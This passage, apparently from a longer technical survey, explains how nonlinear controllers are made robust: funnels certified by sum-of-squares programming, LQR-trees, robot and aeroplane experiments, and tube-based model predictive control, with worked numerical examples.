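The linear tube works because the error follows the same equation all along the plan. In a nonlinear system, that equation changes with the state. A hanging pendulum swings back after a push, while one balanced upright falls over, so a correction that suits one part of a plan can fail in another. Roboticists approached this problem differently, fixing a goal and asking from which states a given controller would reach it.

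### From one funnel to a chain

In 1985 Matthew Mason, who studied how robots handle objects, popularised the picture of a feedback policy as a funnel, which takes a wide set of starting states to a narrow set of final ones. For example, when a gripper with two flat fingers closes on a loose block, the block turns until it lies flat between them. The block's angle is then known without being measured.

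Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek chained such funnels in 1999. Their robot arm juggled balls among obstacles (Reist, Preiswerk and Tedrake, 2016, *Feedback-Motion-Planning with Simulation-Based LQR-Trees*). Each controller brought the system into the next controller's funnel, where the robot switched to that controller. Planning a motion meant finding a sequence of funnels in which each outlet lay inside the next inlet and the last outlet lay in the goal.

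The difficulty was finding the width of each inlet. In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) note that engineers had to estimate it by trial and error, which kept the idea from spreading to other systems with complicated dynamics. Their method computes the inlet from the equations of motion and then builds a tree of funnels automatically.

### Building one funnel

The method works in continuous time, with dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. It begins at the goal. Near the goal the dynamics are almost linear, $\dot{\bar x} \approx A\bar x + B\bar u$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are the deviations from the goal state and from the action that holds the system there. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the feedback $\bar u = -K\bar x$ that minimises the total of $\bar x^T Q \bar x + \bar u^T R \bar u$ over time for this linear model.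 The designer chooses the matrices $Q$ and $R$ to weigh deviations against effort. The lowest achievable total from a given deviation, the cost-to-go, is $\bar x^T S \bar x$, and the matrix $S$ solves the Riccati equation

$$0 = Q - SBR^{-1}B^TS + SA + A^TS, \qquad K = R^{-1}B^TS.$$

For the linear model, the cost-to-go always falls over time, because each passing moment accounts for part of the remaining cost. This makes $V(\bar x) = \bar x^T S \bar x$ a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function of the real, nonlinear system. The next step is to find how far from the goal $V$ still falls for that system.

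A system with one state variable shows the calculation:

$$\dot x = x^3 + u, \qquad \text{goal } x = 0, \qquad Q = R = 1.$$

The linear model at the goal is $\dot x \approx u$, so the Riccati equation reduces to $S^2 = 1$. This gives $V = x^2$ and the feedback $u = -x$. Under the true dynamics,

$$\dot V = 2x\,(x^3 - x) = -2x^2(1 - x^2),$$

which is negative as long as $0 < |x| < 1$. From there the controller brings the system to the goal. Beyond 1 the cubic term wins and the state runs away, although the linear model predicts success from everywhere.

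To reach the goal from outside this region, the designer needs a trajectory. Tedrake and colleagues obtain the nominal trajectory $x_0(t)$ and its actions $u_0(t)$ from a numerical optimiser. They then linearise the dynamics at every point along it, so that $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ change with time, and solve the time-varying Riccati equation backwards from the end:

$$-\dot S = Q - SBR^{-1}B^TS + SA + A^TS, \qquad S(t_f) = Q_f.$$

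The resulting policy is $u = u_0(t) - K(t)\,\bar x$, with $\bar x = x - x_0(t)$. Its correction is the ancillary feedback of the linear tube with a gain that varies along the way. The candidate is again the cost-to-go, $V(\bar x,t) = \bar x^TS(t)\bar x$, and the funnel at time $t$ consists of all deviations with

$$V(\bar x,t) \le \rho(t).$$

This is an ellipsoid around the nominal state. The matrix $S(t)$ gives its shape and the level $\rho(t)$ its size. The set is a funnel if it satisfies one condition on its boundary:

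$$V(\bar x,t) = \rho(t) \;\Longrightarrow\; \dot V(\bar x,t) \le \dot\rho(t).$$

A run can leave the funnel only by crossing the boundary, which requires $V$ to exceed $\rho$. In *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Jaffar (2026) adds time to the state as an extra variable to prove that the condition prevents this. At every boundary point, the motion then points into the set or along its edge, and by a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, every run that starts in such a set stays in it. The condition does not limit $V$ inside the funnel, where the deviation may grow for a while.

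In the example, suppose the system starts at $x = 1.5$, outside the region of the goal controller. Let the nominal trajectory move to 0 at constant speed in 1.5 seconds. Then $A(t) = 3x_0^2$, and the deviation follows

$$\dot{\bar x} = -(S - 3x_0^2)\,\bar x + 3x_0\bar x^2 + \bar x^3.$$

The funnel must end inside the goal controller's region, so let it end at $\rho = 0.81$, which means ±0.9. Solving backwards for the largest level that the boundary condition allows gives:

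| Time (s) | Nominal state $x_0$ | $S$ | Level $\rho$ | Half-width of the funnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 11.85 | 3.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The inlet covers all starting states from about 0.95 to 2.05. The funnel is narrowest (about ±0.36) after a third of a second, and its outlet is wider than its inlet. The wider outlet is acceptable because the goal controller can handle any state within ±1.

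The calculation uses the equations of the whole closed loop, including the policy. In principle the policy could be any known function, but the standard check of the condition requires polynomials, so one would first have to bound or approximate a neural network with polynomials.

### Proving the condition with sums of squares

With one state variable, the boundary is two points, which take two calculations to check. With several variables, it is a surface with infinitely many points, and sum-of-squares (SOS) programming checks all of them at once if $f$, $V$ and the policy are polynomials.

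A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. For example, $2x^2 - 2xy + y^2$ equals $x^2 + (x-y)^2$. To find such a decomposition by computer, write the polynomial as

$$p(x) = m(x)^T G\, m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ lists all products of the variables up to half the degree of $p$. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of the matrix $G$. If some $G$ satisfies them and has no negative eigenvalues, $p$ is a sum of squares. The search for such a matrix is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation that standard software can solve.

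The test can fail for a polynomial that is never negative. Jaffar gives the classic example, $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$, which Theodore Motzkin found. But the test is tractable, whereas deciding exactly whether a polynomial of degree four or higher can be negative is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The funnel condition only has to hold on the boundary, so the proof needs a way to ignore all other points. The S-procedure does this with a multiplier, an extra polynomial $\lambda$ that the computer is free to choose. It looks for a $\lambda$ such that

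$$\dot\rho - \dot V - \lambda\,(\rho - V) \quad \text{is a sum of squares.}$$

On the boundary $\rho - V$ is zero, the multiplier term vanishes, and what remains says that $\dot\rho - \dot V \ge 0$. Away from the boundary the term can take any value that helps. To prove a statement for the whole inside of a set, as at the goal, the multiplier must itself be a sum of squares. In the example, the multiplier $2x^2$ gives

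$$-\dot V - 2x^2(\rho - V) = 2(1-\rho)\,x^2,$$

which is a square for every $\rho$ below 1. This one line proves that $V$ falls throughout the region.

If the computer has to find $V$ and $\rho$ as well, the expression contains the products $\lambda V$ and $\lambda\rho$ of unknown polynomials, so the problem is no longer convex. It is still linear in $\lambda$ when $V$ and $\rho$ are fixed, and vice versa, so the usual method alternates between the two. It finds multipliers that certify the current funnel, then keeps them fixed while it improves the funnel, and repeats. No round can make the result worse, because the previous funnel remains a valid answer. The funnel's size eventually converges, though not necessarily to the best possible value, and the first round needs a funnel that can already be certified. Tedrake and colleagues avoided most of this by keeping $V$ equal to the LQR cost-to-go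 and searching only for the level, one time interval after another from the end to the start.

Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012), in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, also optimize the feedback. The feedback multiplies the slope of $V$ in $\dot V$, which adds another product, so they cycle through three steps, two of which enlarge the funnel.

### Actuator limits and disturbances

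A motor that has reached its limit no longer follows the feedback law. Tedrake and colleagues therefore prove the condition separately for each case, with the actuator at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. With $m$ actuators there are $3^m$ combinations, so an aeroplane with four inputs has 81. Majumdar and colleagues instead require the feedback to stay within the limits everywhere in the funnel. The number of conditions then grows only in proportion to the number of actuators, but the funnel gets smaller. Linear tube controllers make the same trade-off when they reserve part of the actuator's range for corrections.

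The funnels so far assume exact dynamics. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2017) add a bounded disturbance $w$ and require the boundary condition for every allowed value of it:

$$V(\bar x,t) = \rho(t) \;\Longrightarrow\; \dot V(\bar x,t,w) < \dot\rho(t) \quad \text{for all } w \in \mathbb{W}.$$

The SOS programme includes $w$ as another variable and uses additional multipliers to restrict the proof to allowed values of $w$. The disturbance can change at every instant in the most harmful way, as in the linear tube.

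In the one-variable example, let $\dot x = x^3 - x + w$ near the goal, with $|w| \le W$. A funnel of constant half-width $r$ then needs $r - r^3 \ge W$. For $W = 0.2$, this holds for every $r$ from 0.21 to 0.88, so the controller pulls any state that starts within ±0.88 towards the band ±0.21 and keeps it there. The left side never exceeds 0.385, so no such funnel exists for a stronger disturbance. Without the cubic term, the system would be linear and the tube would have half-width $W$ for a disturbance of any size.

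Disturbances also changed what designers look for. Tedrake and colleagues fix the outlet and maximize the inlet, so that a few funnels cover many starting states. Because a narrow funnel fits between obstacles, Majumdar and Tedrake instead fix the inlet and look for the smallest funnel that contains every possible run, which makes their funnels closer to tubes.

### Growing a tree

The LQR-tree algorithm combines single funnels into a policy for a whole region of the state space. It starts with the funnel of the goal controller and then repeats the following steps:

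1. Pick a random state. If an existing funnel already contains it, discard it and pick another.
2. Plan a trajectory from the state to any point on the tree. If the planner finds none, discard the state for now.
3. Compute the time-varying LQR feedback along the trajectory and certify a funnel whose outlet fits into the tree's existing funnels.
4. Add the trajectory, its feedback and its funnel to the tree as a new branch.

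In the example, the random state was 1.5, and one new branch extended the covered region from states between −1 and 1 to states between −1 and about 2.05. To run the finished policy, the controller finds the branch and time at which the current state lies deepest inside a funnel, then follows that branch and its successors to the goal. It searches again only if a disturbance pushes the state out of the funnel, because constant searching can make it switch rapidly between branches.

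Tedrake and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing up. They stopped adding branches once 1,000 random states in a row lay inside funnels, which took 13.25 branches on average. An ordinary random tree, which stores paths without feedback regions, had 5,600 nodes for a pendulum, but each branch of the LQR-tree takes far longer to compute. The stopping rule tests coverage only statistically, because if 0.3% of the states were still uncovered, 1,000 random states would all land inside funnels with a probability of about 5%.

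Tedrake and colleagues also prove that the algorithm has a property they call probabilistic feedback coverage. With probability one, the funnels fill the entire set of states from which the goal can be reached as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The proof is by contradiction. If some region of that set stayed uncovered forever, random sampling would eventually hit it, the planner would eventually connect the sample to the tree, and the new funnel would cover part of the region.

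The theorem assumes that sampling can hit every part of the state space, that the linear feedback can stabilise every trajectory, and that the planner has some chance of success from every state that can reach the goal. The last assumption is the hardest to check. The theorem does not give the number of branches needed to reach a given level of coverage, and it does not account for disturbances. In a second simulated example, the goal could not be reached from part of the state space. The algorithm placed ever smaller funnels against the border of that part, so covering every state that can reach the goal would take an unlimited number of funnels.

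An LQR-tree serves one goal and one set of obstacles. In *Multi-Query Feedback Motion Planning with LQR-Roadmaps*, Majumdar, Tobenkin and Tedrake replaced the tree with a precomputed network of funnels, for robots that are given their goal only when they start to move.

### Funnels checked by simulation

SOS proofs need polynomial dynamics and considerable preparation. Reist and colleagues replaced the proof with a search for counterexamples. For each point on a new trajectory, the algorithm first assumes that the point's feedback can bring every state in the region of interest to the goal. It then simulates the policy from random states. When a run misses the goal or breaks a limit, the algorithm shrinks the assumed region until it excludes the failed state. It can also use the later part of the failed run to shrink the funnel at later points on the trajectory.

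This method works for almost any system a computer can simulate. The policy can even be an MPC controller, which has no simple formula. Limits on the state are also easy to include. Reist and colleagues used the method on a laboratory cart that balances a pole while moving on a short rail, where SOS certification would have been awkward.

A certified funnel is normally smaller than the true one, since the proof can fail for states that are safe. A funnel found by simulation starts out too large and shrinks toward the true one, so at any finite time it may still contain states that fail. Reist and colleagues show that, in the limit, the states the policy assigns to a given funnel include no failing states, except for a set of volume zero. They recommend running a fresh set of random tests on the finished policy to estimate its success rate with a confidence interval.

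Overlapping funnels can also hide failures, because the algorithm moves on after the first successful run from a state and never tests the other funnels that contain that state. For a simulated pendulum, testing them all took about seven times as long and added about 50% more points to the tree. Reist and colleagues decided against testing every funnel because they wanted a policy that works as a whole rather than an exact map of each funnel.

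### Swinging up an Acrobot

Majumdar and colleagues ran what they believe was the first hardware test of SOS funnels. Their robot, an Acrobot, is a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow. It has to swing itself upright and balance there. The elbow's friction drive slips above 5 newton-metres, so the controller can use little torque.

The state has four variables, two angles and two angular velocities. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to measurements, replaced the dynamics with a third-degree polynomial and checked the funnel condition at 105 points in time. The alternation took 39 rounds of about two minutes each. Choosing the feedback and the funnel together produced a much larger funnel than plain LQR feedback did, and its inlet contained the entire inlet certified for LQR.

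They then started the robot 30 times from random states inside the funnel, and it swung up and balanced every time. The state stayed in the funnel for most of each run but left it towards the end of some runs. It never left the funnel in 100 simulated runs. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the violations came from errors in the model and in the estimated velocities, especially the slipping drive, which the certificate didn't cover. $V$ is also very steep near the end of the motion, so a small deviation is enough to cross the boundary.

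The robot therefore succeeded in runs where its certificate had failed. The controller worked very well, but the experiment showed that the real state can leave this funnel. A certificate that allowed for a bounded disturbance could have covered the model errors, but it would have given a different funnel or possibly none.

### A glider and an aeroplane

In 2014 Joseph Moore and colleagues used LQR-trees to make a fixed-wing glider perch on a string. According to Reist and colleagues, the funnels' starting set contains the states that the launcher produces, and their goal set contains the states in which the glider achieves the perch.

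Majumdar and Tedrake flew a 77-gram model aeroplane with a wingspan of 44 cm through obstacles in a room with motion-capture cameras. Their model of its dynamics has 12 state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change) and four inputs. They measured some of the parameters directly and fitted the others to flights of about half a second. A launcher threw the aeroplane at 4 to 5 m/s. They measured how much its starting state varied over about 50 launches, and used an ellipsoid around these states as part of the inlet.

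They first tested a single funnel, for a left turn, which had taken about an hour to compute. The aeroplane stayed inside it in all 12 dimensions on each of 30 flights from different starting states. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The funnel also did not allow for disturbances or model error, so the flights show that the model was good enough for indoor flight in still air, but give no evidence about wind.

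The second experiment used a library of 40 funnels computed in advance, because SOS programming is too slow to run in flight. A finished funnel remains valid when the planner shifts it sideways, forwards or upwards, because the aeroplane's dynamics don't depend on where it is in the room. The planner therefore only has to find a funnel and a shift that put the current state inside the inlet and keep the funnel clear of obstacles. For ellipsoidal inlets and convex obstacles, this leads to a small convex problem for each funnel.

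The rule for chaining two funnels is similarly relaxed. The outlet of the first must lie inside the inlet of the second only in the coordinates that affect the dynamics, such as speed and tilt, because the second funnel can be shifted to match the position. The aeroplane flights didn't need this rule, because the room was so short that each flight used only one funnel.

Majumdar and Tedrake set up 15 obstacle courses with poles and a hoop 90 cm wide. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the aeroplane's wingspan. The planner received the obstacles' positions only after the launch. The aeroplane got through 14 of the 15 courses, and got through one of them five more times. Majumdar and Tedrake repeated the few flights in which the launch went wrong and the planner switched off the propeller.

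In the failed flight, the aeroplane clipped a pole after the planner chose an unusually aggressive manoeuvre that drove the control surfaces to their limits. Majumdar and Tedrake had left these limits out of the funnels to save computing time, so the certificate for this manoeuvre didn't apply to the real aeroplane. As with the Acrobot, the failure came from an omitted assumption.

They tested bounded disturbances only in simulation. One example was a ground vehicle whose speed could vary between 9 and 11 m/s. In 100 random obstacle fields, a planner with 20 funnels usually got further before a collision than a planner that picked whichever of the same trajectories stayed furthest from the obstacles. The funnels helped because some manoeuvres are more sensitive to disturbances than others. In one scene, the vehicle could pass between two close obstacles or swerve around them. The planned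 path for the swerve stayed further from the obstacles, but only the funnel for the straight path was free of collisions.

The other example was a simulated quadrotor in a crosswind that could change its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². For comparison, a 4 m/s gust would accelerate the 2 kg drone in the fan experiment by about 0.24 m/s². Majumdar and Tedrake derived conditions on the size and spacing of obstacles under which the planner always finds a safe funnel, so the quadrotor can fly indefinitely without a collision.

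### What the certificate leaves out

Most of these funnels are called "certified", but they depend on approximations. Jaffar examined them with an open-source implementation of the method. The main test system was a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, in which the controller sets the speed and turning rate. Its dynamics contain sines and cosines, so Jaffar replaced them with third-degree Taylor polynomials around the nominal trajectory. The proof holds only for these polynomials, which are least accurate far from the trajectory, at the funnel's boundary, where the condition has to hold.

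To see whether this matters, Jaffar tested the condition with the true dynamics on three funnels of different sizes. For each funnel, he checked 1,000 random points on the boundary at each of 39 moments. No point violated the condition, and the smallest margin was 0.6% of the rate at which the level $\rho$ was changing.

As Jaffar points out, this is evidence rather than a guarantee. If the condition fails in 0.1% of the directions at one of the 39 moments, a thousand random directions have a 37% chance of missing the failure. Neither the test nor the SOS programme covers the time between those moments. A full proof would need a bound on the Taylor error. The programme could then treat that error as another disturbance, as Limon and colleagues did with the errors of their linear tank model. Alternatively, the designer can sometimes avoid the Taylor error by treating the sine and cosine as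 extra variables whose squares add up to one, but this adds dimensions to the problem.

The result also depends on the initial guess. Jaffar tried 16 initial funnels for the same trajectory. Seven broke the inlet or outlet requirements, and four more were too wide to certify. A quick check can detect the first kind of failure in advance. The other five led to funnels whose volumes differed by less than 5%.

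### How the cost grows

The matrix $G$ in the SOS test has one row for each product of variables up to degree $d$, where $d$ is half the degree of the polynomial to be certified. For $n$ state variables this makes

$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

rows. The number of entries therefore grows roughly with the fourth power of $n$ for $d = 2$ and with the sixth for $d = 3$. Doubling a large number of state variables multiplies the entries by about 16 or 64, and the software needs one such matrix for every moment at which it checks the condition. Jaffar measured the time for one round of the alternation on a laptop processor with six cores:

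| System | State variables | Moments in time | Matrix size, $d=2$ | Time per round | Matrix size, $d=3$ | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 40 | 10 × 10 | 7.8 s | 20 × 20 | 15.5 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 25 | 15 × 15 | 7.1 s | 35 × 35 | 20.8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 25 | 91 × 91 | 4.6 min | 455 × 455 | did not finish |

Most of this time went into setting up the semidefinite programme, which better software could do once instead of in every round. For the quadrotor, solving it took only 9 to 20% of the total, but the solver's share rises quickly with the number of state variables. Per moment in time, the solver took about 650 times as long for the quadrotor as for the unicycle. Higher-degree multipliers, which raise $d$, brought little benefit in the small systems. Going from degree two to six shrank the unicycle's funnel by 4% and took four times as long to compute.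 For the cart, the funnel shrank by 9% and the computing time rose ninefold.

For a robot with 36 state variables, the same formula gives a matrix with 703 rows at $d = 2$ and 9,139 rows at $d = 3$. The larger matrix has about 42 million separate entries for each moment. Methods that divide the state space into a grid run out of memory much earlier. Majumdar and Tedrake put the limit for grid methods at about five or six dimensions unless the system has a special structure. Some versions of the SOS test need less computation because they allow only matrices of a simpler form, which replaces the semidefinite programme with a linear or second-order cone programme. These versions can handle more state variables, but they fail to certify some funnels that the full test would accept.

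## Tubes for nonlinear systems and tubes that change size, from 2010

A library of funnels covers only the trajectories that someone has computed in advance. A predictive controller makes a new plan at every step, so its tube must hold around plans that don't exist yet. In a linear system one set $Z$ can do this, because the plan drops out of the error equation. In a nonlinear system $x^+ = f(x,u) + w$ it stays in:

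$$e^+ = f(z+e,\,u) - f(z,v) + w.$$

To see the effect, add a cubic term to the linear example, $x^+ = 1.2x + 0.1x^3 + u + w$, and keep the feedback $u = v - 0.7e$ and the limits $|w| \le 0.1$ and $|x| \le 1$. The error now follows

$$e^+ = 0.5e + 0.1\left[(z+e)^3 - z^3\right] + w.$$

Near the target the cubic term hardly matters, and a band of about ±0.2 is still invariant. Around $z = 0.8$, an error of 0.2 can grow to 0.25 in one step, and no band is invariant around a plan that rests there. To use one band for all plans, a designer has to assume the weakest error reduction found anywhere within the limits, a factor of 0.8 per step. The band is then ±0.5, and the plan must also stay within ±0.5.

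With more state variables, even finding such a band is hard. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2017) write in *Robust MPC for tracking of nonholonomic robots with additive disturbances* that designing a feedback law together with its invariant set is usually intractable. They managed it for a two-wheeled robot by controlling a point ahead of the axle. Researchers have found several more general ways to avoid the problem.

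### A second predictive controller

*Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control* (Mayne, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2011) replaced the linear feedback with a second MPC controller. The first controller plans the nominal trajectory $z^*$ with actions $v^*$. The second, the ancillary controller, measures the real state and computes actions that bring it back to $z^*$, minimising a penalty on deviations from $z^*$ and $v^*$.

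Falugi and Mayne, in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty* (2011), give the mathematics. Let $V(x,t)$ be the lowest ancillary cost from state $x$ at time $t$. It is zero on the nominal trajectory, and near the trajectory it satisfies

$$V(x^+, t+1) \le \rho\, V(x,t) + c\,|w|, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

This is the scalar error recursion again, with the cost $V$ in place of the error. If the disturbance is at most $W$, then once the state is inside the set where $V(x,t) \le cW/(1-\rho)$, it stays inside as the set changes with $t$. The sets for all times $t$ form the tube. Their shape changes along the trajectory because the cost of returning depends on the local dynamics.

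$V$ has no formula, since each value is the result of an optimisation. Falugi and Mayne call it virtually impossible to determine the tube explicitly, so they choose the tightened limits by trial. The designer simulates many starting states, targets and disturbances, tightens the limits if a run violates the real ones, and loosens them if every run stays well within the real ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't ensure exact constraint satisfaction. The theorem proves that a tube exists, but the trials don't establish whether the chosen margins contain it.

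They applied the method to a simulated solar power plant whose state consists of 12 temperatures. The temperatures had to stay between 290 and 620 K, and trials led them to plan within limits of 295 and 615 K. The disturbance came from neglected dynamics in the power block, which react to the flow of the heating fluid. Keeping the flow within about 2.5 units of its resting value kept this disturbance below 0.48, so the controller itself maintained the bound its tube relied on. While the plant was moving to its target, the trajectories spread less than with ordinary MPC. Sun and colleagues point out that the method has to solve two optimisation problems online.

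### A known approach rate

Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, describe the tube by a single number, its size $s$. They assume that some feedback makes neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a known rate. Let $d(x,z)$ measure the distance between a real and a nominal state. Without disturbances, it must satisfy

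$$d(x^+,z^+) \le \rho\, d(x,z), \qquad \rho < 1,$$

for all pairs of states that are close enough together. The square of $d$ is called an incremental Lyapunov function, because it shows convergence between two trajectories rather than to a fixed target. A disturbance can add at most $\bar w$ to the distance per step. The planner therefore predicts the tube size along with the state and tightens each limit $g_j(x,u) \le 0$ in proportion:

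$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_{k+1} = \rho s_k + \bar w, \qquad g_j(z_k,v_k) + c_j s_k \le 0.$$

The constant $c_j$ is the amount of limit $j$ that each unit of tube size uses up. The designer needs $\rho$, $\bar w$, the constants $c_j$, the range in which the approach rate holds and a terminal set, all computed offline. In the cubic example, $d = |x-z|$ and $\rho = 0.8$, so the half-width is 0.1 after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.24 after three, and it approaches 0.5 only over a long horizon. The growing tube therefore leaves far more room for the first steps of the plan than the fixed band does.

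The controller can apply the first planned action and plan again from the measured state, so the feedback appears only in the proof. After one step, the real state is at most $\bar w$ away from the old plan's second state. If the new plan follows the old one using the feedback, the gap between the two plans is at most $\rho^k \bar w$ after $k$ further steps. The old tube is larger than the new one by $s_{k+1} - s_k = \rho^k \bar w$ at that point, so the new tube fits inside the old one, which was already within the limits. Recursive feasibility follows as in the linear proof.

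Whether a tube is usable depends on the approach rate. Köhler and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and a horizon of ten steps (3 seconds). They found $\rho = 0.944$ and $\bar w = 0.048$, on a scale where the real limits allow deviations of up to 1 from the target. The tube reaches 0.37 at the end of the horizon. For comparison, they built a tube without feedback, using a Lipschitz constant of 1.8 per step. With their disturbance bound of 0.15 for that method, its radius is 0.9 after three steps, which exceeds the tilt limit of 0.79 radians, and about 67 after ten. The disturbance would have to be 99% smaller for this tube to stay within the limits for ten steps.

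### Deriving the feedback from the tube

The methods so far need a feedback law before they can compute a tube. Villanueva, Quirynen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust MPC via Min-Max Differential Inequalities*, reverse the order for systems of the form $\dot x = f(x,w) + G(x)u$. They describe a convex tube $Y(t)$ by how far it extends in each direction $c$, written $h(c,t) = \max_{x \in Y(t)} c^Tx$. The tube is valid if in every direction

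$$\dot h(c,t) \;\ge\; \min_{u \in \mathbb{U}}\; \max_{w,\,x}\; c^T\!\left[f(x,w) + G(x)u\right],$$

where $w$ ranges over the allowed disturbances and $x$ over the points of the tube that lie furthest out in direction $c$. In words, at every edge of the tube there must be an action that keeps the state from moving outwards faster than the edge does, whatever the disturbance.

The funnel example $\dot x = x^3 + u + w$ has only two edges to check. With $|u| \le 1$ and $|w| \le 0.2$, the best action at an upper edge of 0.9 is $u = -1$. The outward speed is then at most $0.729 - 1 + 0.2 = -0.07$, so the edge can stay where it is. The same holds for any upper edge up to about 0.93. The linear feedback $u = -x$ allowed only about 0.88 with the same disturbance, because it doesn't use the actuator's full strength near the edge.

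For several state variables, Villanueva and colleagues use ellipsoids with a centre $q$ and a shape matrix $Q$. A differential equation for $Q$ replaces the inequality, and a limit $h_i^Tx \le \eta_i$ becomes

$$h_i^Tq + \sqrt{h_i^TQ\,h_i} \le \eta_i.$$

The designer prepares a bound on the nonlinear remainder and an invariant ellipsoid for the end of the horizon. The controller then optimises the tube's ellipsoids online together with the plan, so the tube can stretch, shrink and rotate.

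They simulated a 1 kg cart on a nonlinear spring, whose position had to stay below 0.85 m. The cart started at 0.7 m and was moving towards the limit at 0.7 m/s, with disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in velocity and 0.5 N in force. With ordinary MPC, the cart exceeded the limit in about half of the disturbance scenarios. The tube controller prevented this by rotating the ellipses sharply at the start, with only a slight loss of performance.

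Optimizing the tube's shape and feedback takes much more computation for larger systems. On the ten-variable quadrotor, the shape matrix adds 55 state variables and the feedback adds 30 decision variables. According to figures that Köhler and colleagues quote, each controller update took 81.6 milliseconds, about 500 times as long as the 0.16 milliseconds for ordinary MPC. With a constant disturbance bound, their own method takes no longer than ordinary MPC, although its tube can be wider because its shape is fixed in advance.

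### FaSTrack

Robots often plan with a model so simple that the real machine couldn't follow the plan exactly even in still air. In *FaSTrack* (2017), Herbert, Chen and colleagues treat this mismatch as part of the disturbance. The planner moves a virtual point, and the real robot, called the tracker, pursues it. Offline, a computer solves a game over the relative state $r$ between the two:

$$V(r) = \min_{\text{tracker}}\; \max_{\text{planner, disturbance}}\; \max_{t}\; \|r(t)\|.$$

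The value $V(r)$ is the largest tracking error that can occur over the time horizon, starting from relative state $r$, if the tracker pursues as well as possible and the planner tries to get away (*Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach*, 2024). If the relative state starts where $V(r) \le b$, the error never exceeds $b$ during that time. The method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the partial differential equation that $V$ satisfies.

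The bound $b$ depends on how fast the planned point moves and how hard the robot can accelerate. Suppose both move along a line, where the point can travel at up to speed $P$ and change direction instantly, while the robot can accelerate at up to $A$. If the point suddenly reverses while both are moving at speed $P$, the robot moves $(2P)^2/2A = 2P^2/A$ relative to the point before it matches the new velocity. The robot keeps its largest error smallest by trailing the point by half that distance, so that it overshoots by the same amount, which gives $b = P^2/A$. For $P$ = 1 m/s and $A$ = 2 m/s², this is 50 cm. A gust that can accelerate the robot by 0.24 m/s² reduces its usable acceleration to 1.76 m/s² and raises the bound to 57 cm. Halving the point's maximum speed reduces the bound to a quarter.

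The resulting tube has a constant width around the planned path. Online, the software enlarges every obstacle by the tracking-error bound so that the planner can treat the robot as a point. When the error approaches the bound, a precomputed table supplies the safe action. When the error is smaller, any controller can be used, even one designed only to save fuel. The planner can also choose its motions freely because the game already allows for its worst behaviour, but this makes the bound larger than necessary for a planner that never reverses abruptly.

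*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes a demonstration in which a ten-variable quadrotor model followed a three-dimensional path from a random-tree planner. A grid can't normally handle ten variables, but such models separate into groups of four, four and two, one for each direction of motion. For systems that don't separate, a neural network can approximate $V$, as in the 2024 version. The bound must then also allow for the network's error.

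### Choosing the shape of the tube

Even for linear systems, a tube of constant size wastes space. At the start of a plan the controller has just measured the state, so the error is zero and no margin is necessary. Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues, in *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2010), let the cross-section grow and shrink. It keeps a fixed shape $S$, but the optimiser chooses its scale $\alpha_k$ as well as its centre:

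$$X_k = z_k \oplus \alpha_k S, \qquad \alpha_{k+1} = \lambda \alpha_k + \mu.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which one step of feedback shrinks $S$, and $\mu$ is the size of the disturbance set relative to $S$. The scale $\alpha_k$ tends to $\mu/(1-\lambda)$, and the rigid tube is the case where $\alpha_k = 1$ at every step. In the linear example ($S$ = ±0.2, $\lambda = \mu = 0.5$), a tube that starts at the measured state has half-widths of 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 over the first four steps, while the rigid tube's half-width stays at 0.2.

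An elastic tube has faces with fixed directions, but the optimiser moves each one separately. The tube can thus be wide in position and narrow in velocity at one step, and the reverse at the next. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) goes further and gives each corner of the cross-section its own action, which replaces the linear feedback. The number of extra variables per step shows what this flexibility costs. For ten state variables, three actuators and, except for the ellipsoid, a box-shaped cross-section:

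| Tube | What the optimiser chooses besides the plan | Extra variables per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | nothing | 0 |
| Homothetic | one scale factor | 1 |
| Elastic | the position of each face | 20 |
| Free ellipsoid | shape matrix and feedback | 85 |
| Configuration-constrained | the position of each face and an action at each corner | 3,092 |

*Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) calls methods based on corners impractical for higher-dimensional systems because the number of corners can grow so quickly. A box in ten dimensions, for example, has 20 faces but 1,024 corners. The paper instead builds elastic tubes from zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, so a computer can store each set as a list of segments rather than corners. The formulation also makes the trade-off between accuracy and computing time explicit. Rigid tubes have become easier to use with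 many state variables too. According to *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), recent versions represent the safety margins implicitly and skip most of the offline set computations.

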